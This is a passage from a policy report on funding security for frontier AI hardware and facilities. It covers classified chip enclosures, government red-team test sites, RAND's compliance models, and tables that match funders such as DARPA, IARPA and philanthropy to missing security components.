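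Giving a vendor's engineers security clearances would not be enough to keep classified protections inside a chip secret, because the factory would need the design files and most leading accelerators are made in Taiwan. Classified methods are therefore better suited to a separate enclosure, which a cleared supplier could add in the United States. Many possible suppliers are small, though, and Mitch and colleagues report that start-ups with fewer than 50 employees often find the rules for handling classified information a significant barrier.

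Nevo suggests three ways to transfer the technology. Federal small-business research grants could pay companies to adapt it, but companies with more than 500 employees can't apply, which excludes the main chip vendors. Agencies could license or release some of the technology. The government could also run test sites where experts attack AI hardware, under either the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

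The test sites look most practical, because a vendor could benefit from classified knowledge without receiving it. The vendor would design an enclosure from public research, and cleared testers would attack it using all the methods the government knows. They would report which part failed without explaining how they broke it. Repeated reports would still reveal something about the methods, so the agency might limit how many times a vendor could submit a design.

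Agencies could also restrict secret enclosures to government-owned buildings. Foreign states couldn't buy samples to practise on, and the first pilot could have strong protection sooner. But a private laboratory would have to do its most sensitive work on a government site or accept weaker hardware.

### Research that ends as a prototype

Even if the research reaches readiness level 5, a vendor still has to build the result into a generation of chips, write the drivers and support customers for years. GAPS's entire planned budget would cover about 5 percent of the $1 billion assumed for protecting one accelerator.

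Britain's experience with CHERI suggests that more money for prototypes isn't enough to bring a product to market. CHERI had a working chip, years of public funding and help from Arm, Microsoft and Google, but there is still no CHERI server processor on sale. Server vendors have reason to wait for ready software and customers, software companies for a chip that people use, and customers for both the chip and the software.

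DARPA has avoided this problem when another agency was ready to take over the work. Its GARD programme developed ways to protect AI systems from deceptive inputs and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Hardware is much harder to hand over than software, because a security feature for accelerators needs a chip vendor that has reserved space for it in a particular product.

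A funder could require a vendor to join before the research starts, and could withhold part of the money until the vendor ships the feature. It could also pay for open designs that any vendor may use, such as the Caliptra root of trust. If one vendor left an open encryption engine out of a release, another might still include it.

Buyers will have to provide most of the later funding. The advance purchase commitment described earlier, a 3 percent premium on a million chips, would be worth about 19 times GAPS's planned budget. The US government could also buy, since it wants secure data centers for its own use. Its first order could come from the pilot.

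### RAND's four models of government and industry roles

Whether buyers place such orders depends partly on who sets and enforces security rules. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US compliance programmes in other fields and developed four compliance models for AI. The ratings below are theirs, with the last column reworded to show how heavy the burden would be.

| Model | Who would lead | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
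|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to federal agencies | The General Services Administration, which runs the existing cloud scheme | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Low |

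Under the first model, government testers would try to break into laboratories, and a regulator could suspend a developer's operations. This model suits SL5 best because its requirements would include protection against states, but it needs a new law. Under the second, outside assessors would check developers, and the government could withdraw a developer's permission to sell to agencies. Under the third, the consortium would publish a list of certified companies and remove those that failed.

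None of these models funds research. The first three would give developers a reason to buy protected hardware once it exists. The fourth could supply some of what SL5 needs straight away by letting developers use the government's penetration testing and staff vetting, which they can't easily buy elsewhere. A sensible sequence would begin with that help, then make security a condition of federal contracts when the first products appear, and introduce mandatory standards last.

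### Matching funders to the missing parts

The next table compares how well the main funders suit this work. These judgements are based on the programmes above and assume no large change in any funder's budget.

| Funder | Mandate | Money | Access to frontier hardware | Speed | Record of reaching products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Good fit for risky hardware research | Tens of millions of dollars per programme | Needs a chip vendor as partner | About five years | Strong prototypes, few commercial products |
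| IARPA | Good fit for chip inspection and hidden model behaviour | Unclear | Limited | Several years | Mainly tools for government |
| NSF | Basic research | Up to about $10 million for a large project | Little | Several years | Indirect, through published work and trained people |
| Defense and Energy Departments | Good fit for secure facilities | Could reach billions if Congress agrees | Good | Slow to start | Long experience of running secure sites |
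| NIST and CAISI | Standards and testing | Too little to develop chips | Through cooperation with companies | A year from Action Plan to draft | Standards that contracts often adopt |
| British agencies | Good fit for CHERI and early tests | Tens of millions of pounds | Limited | Six years for CHERI | A research processor and support for a microcontroller |
| Philanthropy | Free to choose | Probably thousands to millions of dollars per grant | Depends on laboratories' help | Months | Standards and mock facilities |

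DARPA is the best candidate to fund the enclosure and the check on sequences of permitted operations, because both need research that a vendor won't pay for on its own. It would have to work faster than it did on its GAPS programme. Philanthropy should fund the small projects that can start within months, and only Congress can realistically pay for full-scale sites.

Defence and intelligence agencies keep some research budgets secret, so work marked "unknown" in the last table may still have funding. The sums are for related programmes, most of which had other purposes.

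| Missing part | Likely funder | Money found |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot facility and full-scale sites | Defense or Energy Department | Tens of billions of dollars proposed |
| Enclosure that resists a state | DARPA, with government testers | Unknown |
| Memory encryption and root of trust | Chip vendors; DARPA for open designs | Unknown |
| Check on sequences of permitted operations | DARPA, after a philanthropic pilot | Unknown |
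| Evidence that a chip has no hidden functions | IARPA | RAVEN, amount unknown |
| CHERI server processor | British government with a processor vendor | £83.5 million public and £200–270 million from industry for the earlier programme, now complete |
| Safer host software | DARPA | TRACTOR, amount unknown |
| Outbound limiter | Philanthropy or a laboratory | $54.4 million planned for GAPS, now complete |
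| Detector for poisoned data | IARPA, NSF or the AI Security Institute | TrojAI, amount unknown; £5 million British fund for AI security in general |
| Secure weight module | DARPA, then buyers through a purchase commitment | Unknown |
| Standards and certification | NIST and philanthropy | Coefficient Giving's support for the SL5 Task Force, amount unknown |
| Speed tests across several servers | AI Security Institute or philanthropy | Grants of up to £200,000 |
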